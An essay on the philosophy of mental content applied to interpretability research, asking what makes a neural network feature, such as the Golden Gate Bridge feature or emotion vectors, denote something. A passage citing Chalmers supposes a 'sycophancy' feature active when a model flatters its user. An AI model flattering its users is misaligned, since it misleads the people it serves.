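# Can functional-role theories of content ground interpretations of neural network internal states?

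## What it means to say that an internal state denotes something

Interpretability researchers try to explain what AI systems are doing in terms people can understand. Some of them study the numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its output, and they often claim that a pattern among those numbers stands for something, such as a city, a bug in a program, an emotion, or a lie. Philosophers have argued for decades about what would make such a claim true of a pattern in a brain. The choice between their theories matters for neural networks too, because the same pattern can count as standing for a bridge on one theory and only for words on another.

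The best-known claim of this kind comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. The researchers isolated a pattern of activity, catalogued as 34M/31164353, and named it the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Nearly all the inputs that activated it most strongly referred to the bridge. Pictures of the bridge also activated it, as did the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. When the researchers held the pattern at ten times its highest recorded value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic then put a version of the model with the pattern turned up online for 24 hours, under the name Golden Gate Claude. It would recommend that a user who asked how to spend ten dollars drive across the bridge and pay the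 toll.

The claim involves an internal state, the thing it names, and a relation between them. The state is a pattern of activity that is present to some degree at each moment of a run, and the thing named is a suspension bridge in California. The relation is that the state *denotes* the bridge, or stands for it, which the literature expresses as "represents", "encodes" or "corresponds to". Nobody doubts that the activity and the bridge exist, but the relation is harder to specify.

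Even the object assigned to the feature varies slightly between descriptions. Templeton and colleagues list the feature as responding to "descriptions of or references to" the bridge. Anthropic described it as sensitive to mentions of the bridge in its announcement, *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, and as the concept of the bridge in its Golden Gate Claude post. Suppose the feature is active when the model reads the menu of a pizzeria called the Golden Gate Bridge. That activity is correct if the state denotes mentions of the name, but mistaken if it denotes the structure across the strait.

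Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues make a claim of the same form in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026). They extracted a pattern for each of 171 emotion words from a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and interpret each pattern as encoding the broad concept of an emotion. One of their test messages for "desperate" came from a user with no savings, 18 months out of work, who had just received an eviction notice; the message never names the emotion. They also found that adding the patterns to the model's internal activity changed its choices. They gave activities a preference rating, a chess-style score computed from the model's choices between pairs. Adding the "hostile" pattern while the model read about certain activities lowered those activities' ratings by 303 points on average.

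A state may denote desperation in a system that is not desperate, just as a novelist can write a desperate character without feeling desperate. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), a reply to the emotion study, is mostly about whether the system has the emotion. It objects that the patterns modulate output without the reorganisation of attention, decision speed and motivation that defines emotion in animals. Even if this is right, the patterns could still denote emotions. Conversely, a state may mark a trait of the system without denoting that trait. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers points out that a "sycophancy" feature which is active when a model flatters its user may mark a trait of the model, with no concept of flattery involved.

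### Activations, features, probes and interventions

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers called *activations*, some of which are the values of single neurons. Anthropic's researchers found that concepts are mostly spread across many neurons, and that most neurons are involved in many concepts. Researchers therefore usually study a *direction*, which is a weighted sum of activations with fixed weights, rather than a single neuron.

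A *sparse autoencoder* is a tool for finding such directions without deciding beforehand what they are for. It is a separate network with two layers. The first turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, and the second tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. Training penalises it for rebuilding badly and also for using many non-zero entries at once. In symbols, it approximates the activations x as

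x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where b is a constant, each d is a direction, and each f is the strength, zero or above, with which that direction is present. In the largest autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained, n was 33,554,432, and on an average token fewer than 300 of the strengths were above zero. Each direction, with its varying strength, is a *feature*. Nothing in the procedure mentions bridges. Somebody looks afterwards at the texts on which a feature is strong and gives it a name. The reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so it may leave a good deal out, and Templeton and colleagues say that they lack rigorous methods for checking whether the features capture what the model computes.

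To build a *probe*, a researcher first picks a property, such as whether a picture shows a cat, then collects activations from cat pictures and other pictures and trains a small model to tell the two sets apart. If the small model succeeds on new pictures, the activations carry information about cats. Sofroniew and colleagues used a simple, related method. They had a language model write stories about characters with a given emotion, averaged the activations over those stories, and subtracted the average across emotions.

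An *intervention* changes an internal state during a run to see what else changes. Examples are holding the bridge feature at ten times its maximum and adding "hostile" to the activations. Drawing on the philosophy of content, Chalmers connects probes to the information a state carries, which depends on the state's causes, and interventions to the state's use, which depends on its effects.

### The state and its content

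Interpretability researchers have used the word "feature" both for parts of a network and for what those parts represent. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects examples from two influential papers. Chris Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of something in a network. But they also described neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", where the features are parts of a dog. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues mostly used the word for properties such as redness or a left-facing curve, but they also called curve detectors, which are parts of a network, a feature.

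Philosophers distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation from its *content*, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) recommends that interpretability researchers do the same. The vehicle is the internal state. The content is what the state is about, which determines when the state is correct or mistaken. A researcher can be right about one and wrong about the other. For example, direction 34M/31164353 may be a real, recurring pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet even if "Golden Gate Bridge" is the wrong label for it. The label for a candidate state found by an autoencoder is a further hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

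### Correlation and the cow at night

The obvious evidence that an internal state denotes something is that the two occur together. This evidence relies on the simplest theory of content, that a state denotes whatever reliably causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal theories of mental content* (2010) starts from this theory, on which thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them. Chalmers observes that the theory matches a common practice in the study of networks, where researchers label a unit "cat" if it typically fires in response to cats.

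Suppose that horses reliably cause a certain state in a person, and that the state denotes horses. One dark night, a cow at the far end of a field causes the same state. We would naturally say that the person has mistaken the cow for a horse, but the simple theory cannot count this as a mistake. If cows on dark nights reliably cause the state, the theory implies that the state denotes *horse or cow at night*, and the animal in the field is a cow at night. The same reasoning applies to every other apparent error, because the theory counts anything that reliably causes the state as part of what it denotes. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

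A theory of content has to allow for error, because a state's content determines when the state is correct and when it is mistaken. If the state could never be mistaken, "this state denotes horses" would only summarize what causes it. Interpretability researchers also need to allow for error because they want to explain some of a model's wrong answers by saying that it mistook one thing for another. That explanation requires *misrepresentation*, which happens when a state occurs but what it denotes is absent.

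The Golden Gate Bridge feature raises the same problem as the cow example. At lower strengths it is active for other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments, which Chalmers counts as a sign of fragility. Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations. Weak activity might express low confidence or distance from a central example, the autoencoder might separate features badly, other features might interfere, or the label might be slightly wrong. On some of these explanations the activity is an error about the Golden Gate Bridge, while on others it is a correct response to something broader. We cannot tell which it is just from knowing when the feature is active.

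*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of critical notes on the study, argues that when the feature is active, its activity is usually irrelevant to the bridge, and that the name comes from the strongest examples. Templeton and colleagues can reply that the label fits strong activations very well and that these have the most effect on the model's behaviour. They tested the fit by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well the label matched the text for roughly 1,000 activations. These findings reasonably support giving more weight to strong activations, but they do not show that the weak ones are mistakes. If the label holds only above some threshold, the choice of threshold needs a justification. The researchers also had difficulty measuring how reliably the feature is active when a text does concern the bridge.

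Carefully chosen inputs can rule out some labels. Templeton and colleagues found another feature that was active on a misspelt variable name in three programming languages. It was inactive on the same misspelling in ordinary English, which counts against "typo", and active on division by zero, which counts against "typo in code". They settled on "error in code". But the tests don't rule out other labels that agree with this one on every input tried, and the method revises the label to fit the activity, never counting the activity itself as mistaken.

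A language model's state that seems to denote grief may instead track the words that usually accompany grief, since texts about grief tend to contain those words. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how much can be decoded from such words alone. The study used static word vectors, which represent each word as one fixed list of numbers, based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text, and involve no processing of the sentence at hand. A simple decoder used these vectors to detect each of twelve emotions in stories written to avoid naming them, scoring 0.84 to 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Language models beat static vectors on several of the study's other tests, sometimes by a wide margin, and Barenholtz sets aside evidence from interventions. Still, a probe's success in detecting grief does not rule out the possibility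 that the state tracks only vocabulary.

Some philosophers have tried to repair the causal theory. Jerry Fodor proposed, roughly, that a state denotes horses rather than cows if cows cause it only because horses do, while horses would cause it even if cows did not. He first published this proposal in 1987, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It is hard to apply to a network without knowing what makes one dependence more basic than the other.

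### Functional role

Another remedy is to consider a state's whole *functional role*, which includes its causes, its effects, and what it does for the system. The person by the field might fetch a bridle and walk over to the animal. If it is a horse, the person can bridle it and ride home. If it is a cow, the plan fails, and the person has a reason to look harder next time. However often cows trigger the state, the behaviour it leads to succeeds only with horses. This asymmetry, which is missing from the correlation alone, is a reason to say that the state denotes horses and that the cow was an error.

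A theory of content may not give a unique answer about what a state denotes. Commenting on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan argued that the relations used by informational theories, and by teleological theories, which appeal to what a state is for, hold equally between mental states and cows and between mental states and "cow stages", or temporal slices of a cow. Similarly, a state's link to bridles does not settle whether it denotes horses or horse stages. This much indeterminacy would be tolerable for most claims about networks, but confusing a bridge with its name would not be.

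How far the role extends matters much more. A state's *internal role* consists only of its relations to other states of the same system. The bridge feature has such relations. Anthropic measured how close features are by the neurons they share, and found features for Alcatraz, Ghirardelli Square, the 1906 earthquake and Hitchcock's *Vertigo* near the bridge feature. These are all patterns in the same network.

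The person with the bridle also has an *environmental loop*, a cycle in which a system's output changes its surroundings and the result comes back to adjust its later activity. Golden Gate Claude recommended the bridge to users, but in the demonstration no information came back from the bridge to correct the state. The first phase of a language model's training compares its next-token predictions with existing text and uses the errors to adjust the network's weights, the stored numbers that determine its activations. This *training feedback* is a kind of correction, but whether it can substitute for an environmental loop is one of the main points in dispute.

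### Two kinds of instrumentalism

The classic source for the view that content depends on such loops is the American pragmatist John Dewey. He called his position instrumentalism, meaning that ideas are instruments for directing action and are tested by the results. In the philosophy of science, instrumentalism also commonly means treating talk of electrons as a device for making predictions, whether or not electrons exist. Applied to minds or networks, this second sense becomes the view that content is a convenient fiction. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, is often called instrumentalist in this sense, though Dennett resisted the label.

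The two views disagree about who uses the instrument. On the fiction view, the observer uses it, so "Golden Gate Bridge" is a good label if it helps an engineer predict what Claude 3 Sonnet will write. On Dewey's view, the creature that has the idea uses it, and whether the idea works is a fact about that creature and its surroundings, which an observer can get wrong. An engineer may have good reason to keep a useful label, but its usefulness does not show that the state denotes the bridge.

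### What a judge of such a claim has to settle

The first question is which theory of content the claim relies on. The bridge feature's links to Alcatraz and *Vertigo* are evidence about what it denotes if internal role is enough to determine content, but they are at best part of the evidence needed if content requires feedback from the surroundings.

If a theory of content requires feedback, applying it to a network means identifying an actual feedback loop in that network's training or use and showing that the loop could have shaped the state in question. A chess program and a model that predicts text may differ in this respect even if the same probe works equally well on both.

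The choice of test should follow the choice of theory, because the theory specifies what to test for. The test should show that the state plays the role in question when nobody is forcing its value, and that the state can be wrong, as the bridge feature might be about the pizzeria's menu.

The last step is to decide whether the state denotes the name, the concept, the bridge itself, or San Francisco landmarks in general. Most of the inputs a researcher is likely to try won't distinguish these candidates, so the choice has to rest on the role the state has turned out to play.

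## Dewey's account of meaning and its modern successor

Dewey first set out his view in *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896). The standard explanation of behaviour at the time was the *reflex arc*, in which a stimulus produces a sensation, the sensation sets off a process in the brain, and that process produces a movement. Dewey objected that the arc breaks one continuous activity into separate pieces and then leaves psychologists wondering how the pieces fit together. He thought that a sensation gets its significance from the activity it belongs to, so on his view we have to start from what the creature is doing to find out what an inner state means.

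### The child and the candle

Dewey took his example from William James. A child sees a candle, reaches for it, burns its fingers and pulls its hand away. Dewey's description of this differs from the reflex-arc account, which divides it into two successive arcs: the light causes the reaching, and then the burn causes the withdrawal.

The episode starts with the child looking, which is already an act, since the child turns its head and moves its eyes, and these movements affect what it sees. The sight of the candle then prompts the arm to move, but it also restrains and steers the arm, because otherwise the child would be reaching for nothing in particular. The reaching controls the seeing in turn, because the child is now seeing in order to reach and has to keep its eyes on the candle for its hand to get there.

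Then the child touches the flame, and the burn changes what seeing the light means. The child now sees a light like this one as something that hurts to touch. Dewey argues that the child can learn this only because the pain belongs to the same activity as the looking and the reaching. If the pain had merely followed, unconnected to what the child was doing, it would have taught the child nothing about candles.

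Dewey concludes that the process is a circuit. "Stimulus" and "response" name roles that events play in it, and the same event can play either role. When the child hesitates, for instance, its half-begun reach is the stimulus, and a closer look at the light is the response.

The hesitation comes from a harder version of the example, in which bright things have sometimes been fun to play with, sometimes good to eat, and sometimes painful. The child sees a bright light and does not know whether to reach. For Dewey, this is the same as not knowing what sort of light it is. The light entering the eye may be much the same in all three cases, but reaching has different results. A child who grabs a flame as a plaything has made a mistake, and the burn reveals it. Dewey can call this an error because he looks at how the reaching turns out, whereas the simple causal theory could not call the case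 of the cow at night an error.

### Meaning in shared activity

In *Experience and Nature* (1925), Dewey turned from the solitary child to communication. *Lecture Supplement on Dewey's Experience and Nature* (Hauptli, 2014) quotes the central passage, in which Dewey says that language is at heart cooperation between partners, each of whom adjusts to what the other is doing. In Dewey's example, A points at a flower so that B will bring it. B might at first react only to the moving arm, as a startled animal would. B understands the gesture once he responds instead to the flower as something that A wants. The gesture gets its meaning from how A and B use it to move the flower.

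Meaning is therefore primarily a property of behaviour and secondarily of objects. A traffic officer's whistle, another of Dewey's examples, would be only a noise without the practice of drivers stopping for it. Communication also lets people refer to things that are absent or no longer exist. Two people can discuss a candle that burned out last week, whereas the light guides the child's hand only while the child can see it.

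The philosopher David Lewis later modeled this kind of cooperation precisely, and *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) builds on his model. Lewis began with the lantern code of the American Revolution, one lantern if the British came by land and two if by sea. The man in the church tower had a rule for hanging lanterns, and Paul Revere had a rule for acting on them. Two lanterns meant "by sea" because the two rules together led Revere to give the right warning. If both men had reversed their rules, two lanterns would have meant "by land" and the code would have worked equally well, but if only one of them had, the warnings would have been wrong.

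### Ideas as plans of operation

*Logic: The Theory of Inquiry* (1938) extends the account to reasoning. Dewey held that inquiry begins when something about a situation is doubtful and people do not know how to go on. Henne (2023), in *John Dewey*, illustrates this with a doctor trying to identify an illness. "This patient has jaundice" and "this patient has just returned from a trip to Angola" are facts that locate the problem and supply evidence. "This patient has malaria" is an idea, which directs the doctor to do something, such as order a blood test. Ideas, Dewey wrote, "prescribe operations which, when performed, yield new data". The result may resolve the problem, or the doctor may need another idea.

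Whether something is a fact or an idea depends on its role in the inquiry. If the doctor suspected the patient of faking the illness with make-up, "this patient has jaundice" would be an idea to test. Henne reports that Dewey treated concepts in the same way, as rules for using and interpreting things. Our everyday concept of water is of the liquid that quenches thirst, washes clothes and puts out fires.

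Dewey concluded that propositions put forward during an inquiry are means to an end, so they are effective or ineffective, and only the judgment that closes the inquiry can be true or false. By "true" he meant, roughly, that inquiry had warranted the judgment. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatism* (1998), he tried to avoid controversy by speaking of "warranted assertibility" instead of truth, but critics still charged him with confusion. Some of them took "effective" to mean "useful to somebody", a misreading Henne finds in Bertrand Russell. Dewey meant effective in solving the problem at hand, so a diagnosis that comforts the patient but doesn't explain the jaundice is ineffective.

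### Five conditions for content

Dewey did not draw up a list of conditions for having content, but his texts support one:

1. Action. The state helps to direct something that the system does, as the sight of the candle steers the hand.
2. Consequence. What the system does has a result that depends on its surroundings. The same reach ends in play with one bright thing and in pain with another.
3. Return. The result comes back to the system as part of the same activity, so that it bears on the state that directed the action.
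4. Adjustment. The result changes what the state leads to on later occasions. After the burn, the sight of a flame makes the child hold back.
5. Stake. Some results are better than others for the system or for its activity, so the action can fail.

Action, consequence, return and adjustment make up an environmental loop. A river has something like one, since its current cuts the bed and the altered bed redirects the current. But a river cannot take a wrong course, because no course is better for it than another. Dewey makes the same point in *Knowledge and Speech Reaction*, saying that a reaction to a stimulus involves more than cause and effect because it can be well or badly adapted. He adds that a talking-machine's utterances are not speech or knowledge, since an internal mechanism produces them.

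Dewey is least clear about the stake. In the 1896 article he says that the distinction between stimulus and response makes sense only relative to an end, and his examples of ordered sequences range from a hen sitting on eggs to a self-binding reaper, a farm machine that cuts grain and ties it into sheaves. In a footnote he sets aside the question of whether any of these ends is real and says it is enough that we regard the sequence *as if* it were adapted to some end. That may suffice for a criticism of reflex-arc psychology, but it is a serious gap in a theory of content. If an onlooker supplies the end, the onlooker also decides what counts as failure, and the content becomes a convenient fiction of the kind Dewey's instrumentalism was supposed to avoid.

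### Bickhard's interactivism

The psychologist and philosopher Mark Bickhard has tried to identify goals that don't depend on an observer. His theory, *interactivism*, draws on the pragmatists and on Jean Piaget's studies of how children learn by handling things.

Bickhard also uses a candle, but he is interested in the flame. A flame helps to keep itself going. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax, and the rising hot air draws in fresh oxygen. But when the wax runs low, the flame can do nothing about it. In an example Bickhard takes from Donald Campbell, a bacterium can switch between two ways of keeping itself going, depending on its circumstances. It keeps swimming while the concentration of sugar is rising, and tumbles in a random new direction when the concentration is falling.

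By continuing to swim, the bacterium in effect presupposes that swimming in this direction is good for it. This presupposition can be false, since some bacteria also swim towards saccharin, which does not feed them. Such mistakes are bad for the bacterium whatever anybody thinks about them, because a bacterium that makes them too often dies. But the bacterium cannot discover that it has made one.

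A frog has such means. When a small dark speck crosses its view, the frog enters a state that indicates an opportunity to flick its tongue and eat. If the speck is a thrown pebble, the frog flicks its tongue but does not end up in the condition that normally follows a catch. The indication has failed, and the frog's own nervous system can register the failure and use it.

Suppose a state S of the system indicates that an interaction I, which the system can carry out, will lead to an internal outcome O, meaning a condition of the system itself when I ends. Whether I leads to O depends on some condition E in the surroundings. On Bickhard's account, S thereby implicitly represents that E holds, and S is in error if E does not hold. The system can detect the error by carrying out I and finding that it has not reached O. If the frog never acts on a false indication, it may not discover the error,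 but it could have done so.

Bickhard's account adds to Dewey's conditions a source for the stake, the system's need to keep itself going. It is also stricter about return and adjustment, since the system itself must be able to compare what it got with what it had indicated, not just be reshaped from outside by results. Whether a network whose errors are calculated by a separate training program could meet this condition depends on where the system ends, a question left to the discussion of particular networks.

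### The argument against codes

According to Bickhard, most of cognitive science treats a representation as a code, a state that stands for something because it corresponds to that thing. He and the computer scientist Loren Terveen criticized this assumption at length in *Foundational Issues in Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science* (1995).

Their argument begins with Morse code, in which three dots stand for the letter S. Telegraph operators can use the code because they already know both the dots and the letter, so it gives a new form to content they already have. Now suppose that all of a system's representations are codes. Three dots stand for S, S stands for a sound, and the sound perhaps stands for something else, but the series has to end with a code that does not get its content from another one. The system cannot explain what this last code stands for in terms of anything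 else it represents, and saying that the code stands for whatever it stands for gives it no content. Bickhard concludes that content cannot originate in codes, which only pass it on.

He also argues that a system whose only access to the world is through codes cannot check whether a code matches the world, because it can only compare one code with another. An interacting system can instead compare the outcome it reached with the outcome it indicated, which does not require a second view of the world.

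The argument applies directly to interpretability. A researcher who writes "Golden Gate Bridge" next to feature 34M/31164353 is like the telegraph operator, who knows both the mark and what it stands for. The researcher's table of labels works as a code, but it gives no reason to think that the bridge is available to the network.

A causal theorist will answer that a code does not need a reader. On this view, the series ends with a state that horses cause, and nobody has to know that they cause it. Bickhard replies that many things cause any given state. A horse causes a state in the visual system, but so do the light reflected from the horse and the activity in the retina. Causation alone does not pick out one of these, and the system has no access to the fact that any of them is a cause. I think this reply succeeds against the simple causal theory. It is less effective against philosophers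 such as Ruth Millikan and Nicholas Shea, who use a history of selection or learning to pick out the relevant cause, whether or not the system has access to that history.

Another objection is that requiring system-detectable error is too strict. People die with false beliefs that they had no way of checking, and the bacterium heading for saccharin seems to have gone wrong even though it will never detect the mistake. Bickhard can reply that he requires only a general ability to detect error, and that a system without this ability could not learn from its mistakes. He is surely right about learning, but it does not follow that a state without this kind of check has no content at all. The frog is a difficult case here too, because if it swallows a convincing plastic fly, it may reach the internal outcome that its state indicated and so detect no error, although the plastic will not feed it.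 The state was then correct about the indicated outcome but mistaken relative to the frog's need for food. Bickhard appeals to both standards, and they can imply different things about what the state represents.

Critics can also ask whether the theory is circular, since indicating an outcome sounds like representing it, which is what the theory was meant to explain. The theory makes O an internal condition of the system to avoid this circularity. A thermostat can compare its setting with a reading without representing either, and a nervous system could likewise compare its current condition with one set up in advance.

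This answer makes the contents very thin. The frog's state is about whatever makes flicking and swallowing possible, which need not be a fly. Bickhard draws on Piaget to explain richer contents. A child can look at a toy block from several sides, turn it over, drop it and pick it up again, and each of these interactions makes others possible. This whole web of possible interactions survives if the child carries the block into another room, but not if somebody burns it. For Bickhard, to represent the block as an object is to have this web. To account for numbers and other abstract things, Bickhard proposes further levels at which a system interacts with its own lower-level organisation. The account is persuasive for the toy block, but it is much harder to say which interactions would make up the web for a suspension bridge in a system that has encountered the bridge only in words and pictures.

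### Can a single state carry the meaning?

Dewey's texts contain an objection to labelling internal states at all. In 1896 he insisted that only a whole act can be a stimulus, and that a sensation has no fixed quality of its own. In 1925 he wrote that meaning is not a "psychic existence". Hauptli also quotes his warning against what he called *the* philosophic fallacy, which is mistaking a function that something acquires in a process for a thing that existed before the process began. A researcher who sees what a network does with a direction, and then says that the meaning was in the direction all along, may be making that mistake.

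But the objection does not rule out content for parts. Dewey described sensation, central process and movement as a division of labour within one whole, and a part of a whole can have its own job. A heart valve's function is to stop blood from flowing back, although it stops nothing when it is lying on a table. Similarly, a state could have content because of what it contributes to an act. Dewey allowed something close to this for mental images. He thought that even a faint, fleeting image was an idea if it prompted and guided someone's observations, and that a vivid image might not be an idea.

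If a state's content depends on what it contributes to an act, the content can change when the contribution changes. Suppose a network uses one direction both in selecting its next word and in determining whether it refuses a request. Dewey's account gives us no reason to expect the direction to have the same content in both uses. A careful label would state what the direction denotes in a particular activity, and a researcher who had studied only word selection would not yet have grounds to apply the label to refusals.

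The remaining worry is that if meaning requires shared practices, a state inside a single system seems to have no meaning. Readers of Dewey disagree about how far he thought meaning requires them. *Pre-linguistic meaning* defends the view, which it attributes to both James and Dewey, that actual encounters are the basis of all meaning. Dewey's example of the child burned by a candle fits that reading well. His passages on communication fit it less well, but they concern what language makes possible, such as reference to absent things, and Dewey does not retract his earlier claims about the candle there.

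Lewis's model suggests that the partners could be parts of one system. One part of an animal might enter a state in response to the animal's surroundings, and another part might act on that state, with the animal doing well only if what the two parts do fits together. This would not meet Dewey's standards, because B understands A's pointing by taking account of what A wants, and parts of an animal do not take account of each other in this way. The arrangement may still be enough for the state to be right or wrong about the surroundings.

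### Denotation explained or denotation replaced

In *Two Readings of Representationalism*, Price names Dewey, along with Wittgenstein and Rorty, as a famous critic of the idea that language works by matching the world. If Dewey was right, "this state denotes the bridge" might be the wrong sort of claim, however good the evidence for it.

Bikić and Mukherjee (2024), in *Pragmatist Intelligence*, conclude that a neural network contains patterns useful for fitting a *target function*, the mapping from inputs to outputs that it is supposed to reproduce, and that it needs no represented knowledge, truth or reference in order to work. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs fit the function, and any weights that achieve the fit will do. They do not have to resemble anything in the world, and the network does not have to understand the problem that people are using it to solve.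 Bikić and Mukherjee compare networks to pigeons that researchers trained to pick out breast cancer in medical images, which the birds did without any concept of illness.

They are right that the training procedure doesn't require representation, but it doesn't rule it out either. If a network is trained to output "cat" for pictures of cats, a state that tracks cats may be among the most useful it could have. Such a state would survive training because it is useful, so its usefulness alone is no reason to deny that it represents.

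Bikić and Mukherjee also mostly understand representation as mirroring, which would require a network's structure to resemble the structure of reality. Many defenders of content would reject this view of representation too. The lanterns in the church tower did not resemble the British army, and Bickhard's indications do not resemble flies. At one point Bikić and Mukherjee write that networks validate their "presumed aboutness through patterns of use", which sounds more like a proposal about where content comes from than an attempt to abolish it.

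Their pragmatism also differs from Dewey's. They summarise the pragmatist view of truth as "if it works, it is true", and for a network, working means fitting the target function. For Dewey, an idea works if acting on it resolves a problem in the world. A network can fit a target function by producing outputs that change nothing outside it. It would then have training feedback but no environmental loop, and Dewey's account would not support the claim that its states have content. The anti-representational conclusion may therefore be correct for some networks, but only because they lack an environmental loop that other networks may have, so it does not extend to neural networks in general.

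Henne calls Dewey's theory of meaning non-representationalist because it does not use truth and reference to explain meaning. That leaves open whether meaning can explain reference. One can hold that the two lanterns denote an approach by sea, and explain this entirely by what the two men do with lanterns. Dewey's own wording often suits this reading. He said that communication gives things "representatives" and "surrogates". Henne also argues that Dewey's instrumentalism is compatible with the reality of atoms and electrons. Semioticon's *Dewey, John*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory of signs, describes a sign as a representation of something, or of its occurrence. Salay (2021) thinks that opponents of representation are right to reject the Cartesian picture of it, but that theoretical work has suffered because the two sides ignore each other.

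Dewey's account explains how a state can have a meaning, but it says little about what the state denotes. For example, "a light that hurts to touch" is true of candles, matches and gas rings. We need a further principle to get from the child's circuit to a denotation, such as the principle that a state denotes the condition on which the success of the actions it guides depends. Bickhard's condition E is one version of this, and theories based on selection and learning offer others. Dewey never committed himself to such a principle, so a researcher cannot defend the label "Golden Gate Bridge" just by citing him.

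The pigeons show what difference the principle makes. They received food for pecking correctly at images, regardless of what happened to the patients. For the pigeon, success depended on a visual pattern that led to food, and the trainers had arranged for this pattern to go with cancer. On this account, the pigeon's inner state denotes the pattern and can be mistaken, but "cancer" is the trainers' label for what it denotes.

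## Why a state's role inside the network does not settle what it denotes

Dewey tied a state's meaning to a circuit that runs through the system's surroundings. Another family of theories also ties meaning to function, but in some versions only relations inside the system matter. These versions would suit interpretability research, because a researcher who has a network's weights can trace how its states affect one another but may know little about how they connect to a bridge or a horse.

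### Short arms and long arms

*Functional-role semantics*, also called conceptual-role or inferential-role semantics, holds that the meaning of a representation is the part it plays in an agent's perception, thought and decisions. In *Semantics, conceptual role*, the philosopher Ned Block (1998) includes in this role both what a representation actually does and what it would do in other circumstances. He leaves out effects unrelated to meaning, such as a happy thought improving someone's health.

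The word "and" is the standard example. Someone who accepts "it is raining" and "it is cold" is ready to accept the two joined by "and", and someone who accepts the joined sentence is ready to accept either half. Any symbol that a mind uses in this way means "and". Block adds the vocabulary of Newtonian physics. Terms like "force" and "mass" can't be defined without using related terms, so students learn them together by solving problems with them.

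*Inferentialism, Australian-Style* traces the approach to Rudolf Carnap in the 1930s and Wilfrid Sellars in the 1950s. Sellars's account included inferences within language as well as the moves from perception into language and from language into action. In 1977 Hartry Field gave the inferential part a precise form. Two sentences A and B have the same conceptual role for a person if they are equally probable for that person whatever sentence C the person supposes to be true: P(A|C) = P(B|C) for every C. This definition doesn't mention what the sentences are about, and Field added a separate account of reference.

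Block describes the main choice within the theory as one between short-arm and long-arm roles. A *short-arm* role stops at the agent's sense organs and muscles, so it is purely internal. Gilbert Harman preferred *long-arm* roles, which include the things the agent perceives and acts on. On his version, the role of a thirsty person's thought about water includes the water in the glass. Dewey's circuit is also a long-arm role, but it also requires that the result come back and change what the agent does next.

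### Spiders and ants

Suppose a small network that answers questions about how many legs animals have has four states, P, Q, R and S. When P is active, R follows, and when Q is active, S follows. A researcher proposes that P denotes spiders and R denotes eight, while Q denotes ants and S denotes six. Both transitions are correct under this interpretation, since spiders have eight legs and ants have six. But they are equally correct if P denotes ants and R denotes six, while Q denotes spiders and S denotes eight.

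Looking at more of the network need not rule out the ant reading. Perhaps a further state, T, leads to P. On the spider reading, T denotes spinning webs, which ants don't do, but on the ant reading T can denote building anthills.

| State | Spider reading | Ant reading |
|---|---|---|
| P | spiders | ants |
| Q | ants | spiders |
| R | eight | six |
| S | six | eight |
| T | spinning webs | building anthills |

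Sometimes a relation needs a new reading as well. If the network ranks R above S, the ranking means "greater than" on the spider reading and "less than" on the ant reading.

Hilary Putnam's *permutation argument* shows that this works for a system of any size. Start with an assignment that makes the system's states and transitions come out right. Choose a permutation π, a rule that exchanges the things denoted one for one. Whatever denoted x now denotes π(x). Each relation L becomes a new relation L′, defined so that

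L′(π(x), π(y)) holds exactly when L(x, y) holds.

The new assignment leaves every truth value unchanged, and the network's transitions are the same as before. A state's role inside the network therefore fits both assignments. Adding more states does not rule either one out, because those states can be reassigned too.

The ant reading may look like a trick, because if the network deals with all the whole numbers, the reading has to replace "greater than" with a strange ordering in which six and eight have changed places. David Lewis answered Putnam that some properties and relations are more natural than others, and that an assignment is better for using the natural ones. His restriction is reasonable and removes most of the permuted readings. But how natural an ordering is does not depend on the network, so anyone who relies on naturalness is relying on more than internal role. The restriction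 also leaves some rivals that are not strange. For example, P might denote the word "spider" and R the numeral "8", with the transition reflecting which words and numerals tend to occur together in texts.

A connection to the outside world can settle whether P denotes spiders or ants. Imagine a network with a camera and a trap, where spiders in view activate P, P releases the trap, and the trap holds spiders but lets ants escape. If P denoted ants, it would be wrong almost every time it was active, and that reading could not explain why the trap works. Internal role can then extend the interpretation from a few states with outside connections to many others. For example, once P denotes spiders, R must denote eight if the link between them concerns the number of legs.

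### The two-factor reply

Block's *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986) uses a version of another of Putnam's arguments. Teen, who lives on Earth, has a particle-for-particle duplicate on Twin Earth, a planet just like ours. Both think "Michael Jackson struts", each about the star on her own planet. If the Twin Earth star cannot strut and a stuntman does it for him, Teen's thought is true and her twin's is false, although their heads do not differ in any relevant way.

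Identical internal states commonly denote different things in different copies of the same software. If a company installs the same controller in two identical warehouses, for example, the controller's state for the pallet by the door denotes a different pallet in each warehouse, even though every internal relation is the same.

Many defenders of functional roles have responded by dividing meaning into two factors. The internal factor is the short-arm role, which explains behaviour well. If Block thinks "I am in danger of being run over", he leaps aside. If he thinks "Ned Block is in danger of being run over" but has forgotten that he is Ned Block, he may stay where he is. The external factor covers reference and truth, and needs its own theory, perhaps a causal one. Block's two thoughts differ only in the internal factor.

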